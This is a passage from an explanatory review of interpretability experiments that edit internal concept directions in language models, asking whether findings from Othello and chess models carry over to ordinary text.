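The swap left the passage itself unedited, which may explain part of this result, since the model could still read the passage's language there. It can't explain all of it, because a similar result appeared when the researchers edited every position. In that experiment, they changed the represented length of a line of text from a number in the forties to one in the sixties. The model's answers about the length changed, but it kept breaking lines at the same point. The researchers conclude that the model depends on these directions to answer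 questions and reason about a concept, while routine continuation uses the same information by another route.

They also removed the ten most active of these directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. Scores on MMLU and simple reading tasks stayed almost the same, but accuracy on the prompts with an unspoken step fell to nearly zero in the most severe version. In Anthropic's summary, the model still interacted normally but lost its higher-order cognitive functions. Like the results of Izawa and colleagues, this shows that a model can keep its benchmark scores after an edit has destroyed something important. But the steered models wrote incoherent text, whereas this one continued ordinary text well and failed at reasoning.

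### Do results from chess apply to language?

There is a reasonable case that the findings from Othello and chess carry over to ordinary text. The models share an architecture, and many of the edits take the same form, a vector added to the residual stream. Edits work best in the middle layers of the Typhoon model, as they do in Othello and chess. The Claude directions also carry abstract content mainly between about 38% and 92% of the network's depth, and after that they mostly reflect the next word. Edits that are too strong produce nonsense in both settings. Most importantly, some text edits lead to outputs that are correct only in the target state. Sacramento is the correct answer only after the swap to California, just as the bishop can move from f1 to c4 only after the pawn on e2 is deleted.

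Swapping one concept can also change several answers, much as changing one Othello disc changes every move that depends on it. This suggests that large models, too, sometimes use a single representation in many later computations.

The case against starts with the fact that legal moves in Othello depend on the board at every turn, so training a model only on Othello strongly encourages it to represent the board and use it throughout. Most words in ordinary prose don't depend on any particular fact. A model can write pages about Nadia's journey without using the location of her umbrella, and it can continue a Spanish passage without the concept "Spanish" that it uses to answer questions. Brodjian and colleagues found something similar in simplified Othello games, where edits had little effect even though a probe could read the board almost perfectly.

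Large models also have more ways to recover the original answer. While a chess edit conflicts with the moves in the game record, an edit that replaces Texas with California conflicts with both the word "Dallas" in the prompt and what the model learned about Dallas in training. Lindsey and colleagues found a direct path from Dallas to Austin alongside the one through Texas, so an edit that replaces Texas has to overcome the direct path.

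The target state is also less clear than in chess, where the target board determines exactly which moves are legal. Replacing Texas with California could mean that Dallas is now in California, or that the question is now about a Californian city. The capital is Sacramento either way, but whether the city is still near Fort Worth depends on the reading. Researchers avoid this problem by asking only questions that have the same answer under both readings. This is sensible, but it makes the target look better defined than it is.

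Text edits also look better than they are because a story has countless acceptable continuations, and a damaged model can often produce one that avoids the edited fact altogether. In a chess position, perhaps 30 of the thousands of possible moves are legal, so a damaged model soon plays an illegal move, which a program detects. A coherence rating of 90 is therefore much weaker evidence than a legal move rate of 90%.

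The figures don't support applying the chess percentages to text. The beaker edits recovered 49% and 68% of the lost validity. When researchers checked four consequences of each swap at normal strength, fewer than half of the answers were correct. Both results are below the 81–87% in chess, but the models, edits and scores all differ, so the gap doesn't show that facts in text are inherently harder to edit. There is also no clear trend with model size, since Opus 4.5 did no better than Sonnet 4.5 on the 50 prompts.

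An experiment could separate the effects of the model from those of the missing rules. TextWorld is a program that generates text adventures and tracks every key, chest and door. Li, Nye and Andreas trained probes on its stories but made their edits only in the beaker texts. A researcher could give a TextWorld story to a large general model, edit the model's internal record of where a key is, and use the program to check every later action. If edits failed there too, missing rules could not explain the failure. If they succeeded over many turns, coherent edits would not require a model trained on a single game, and the main difficulty in ordinary prose might be deciding what counts as correct.
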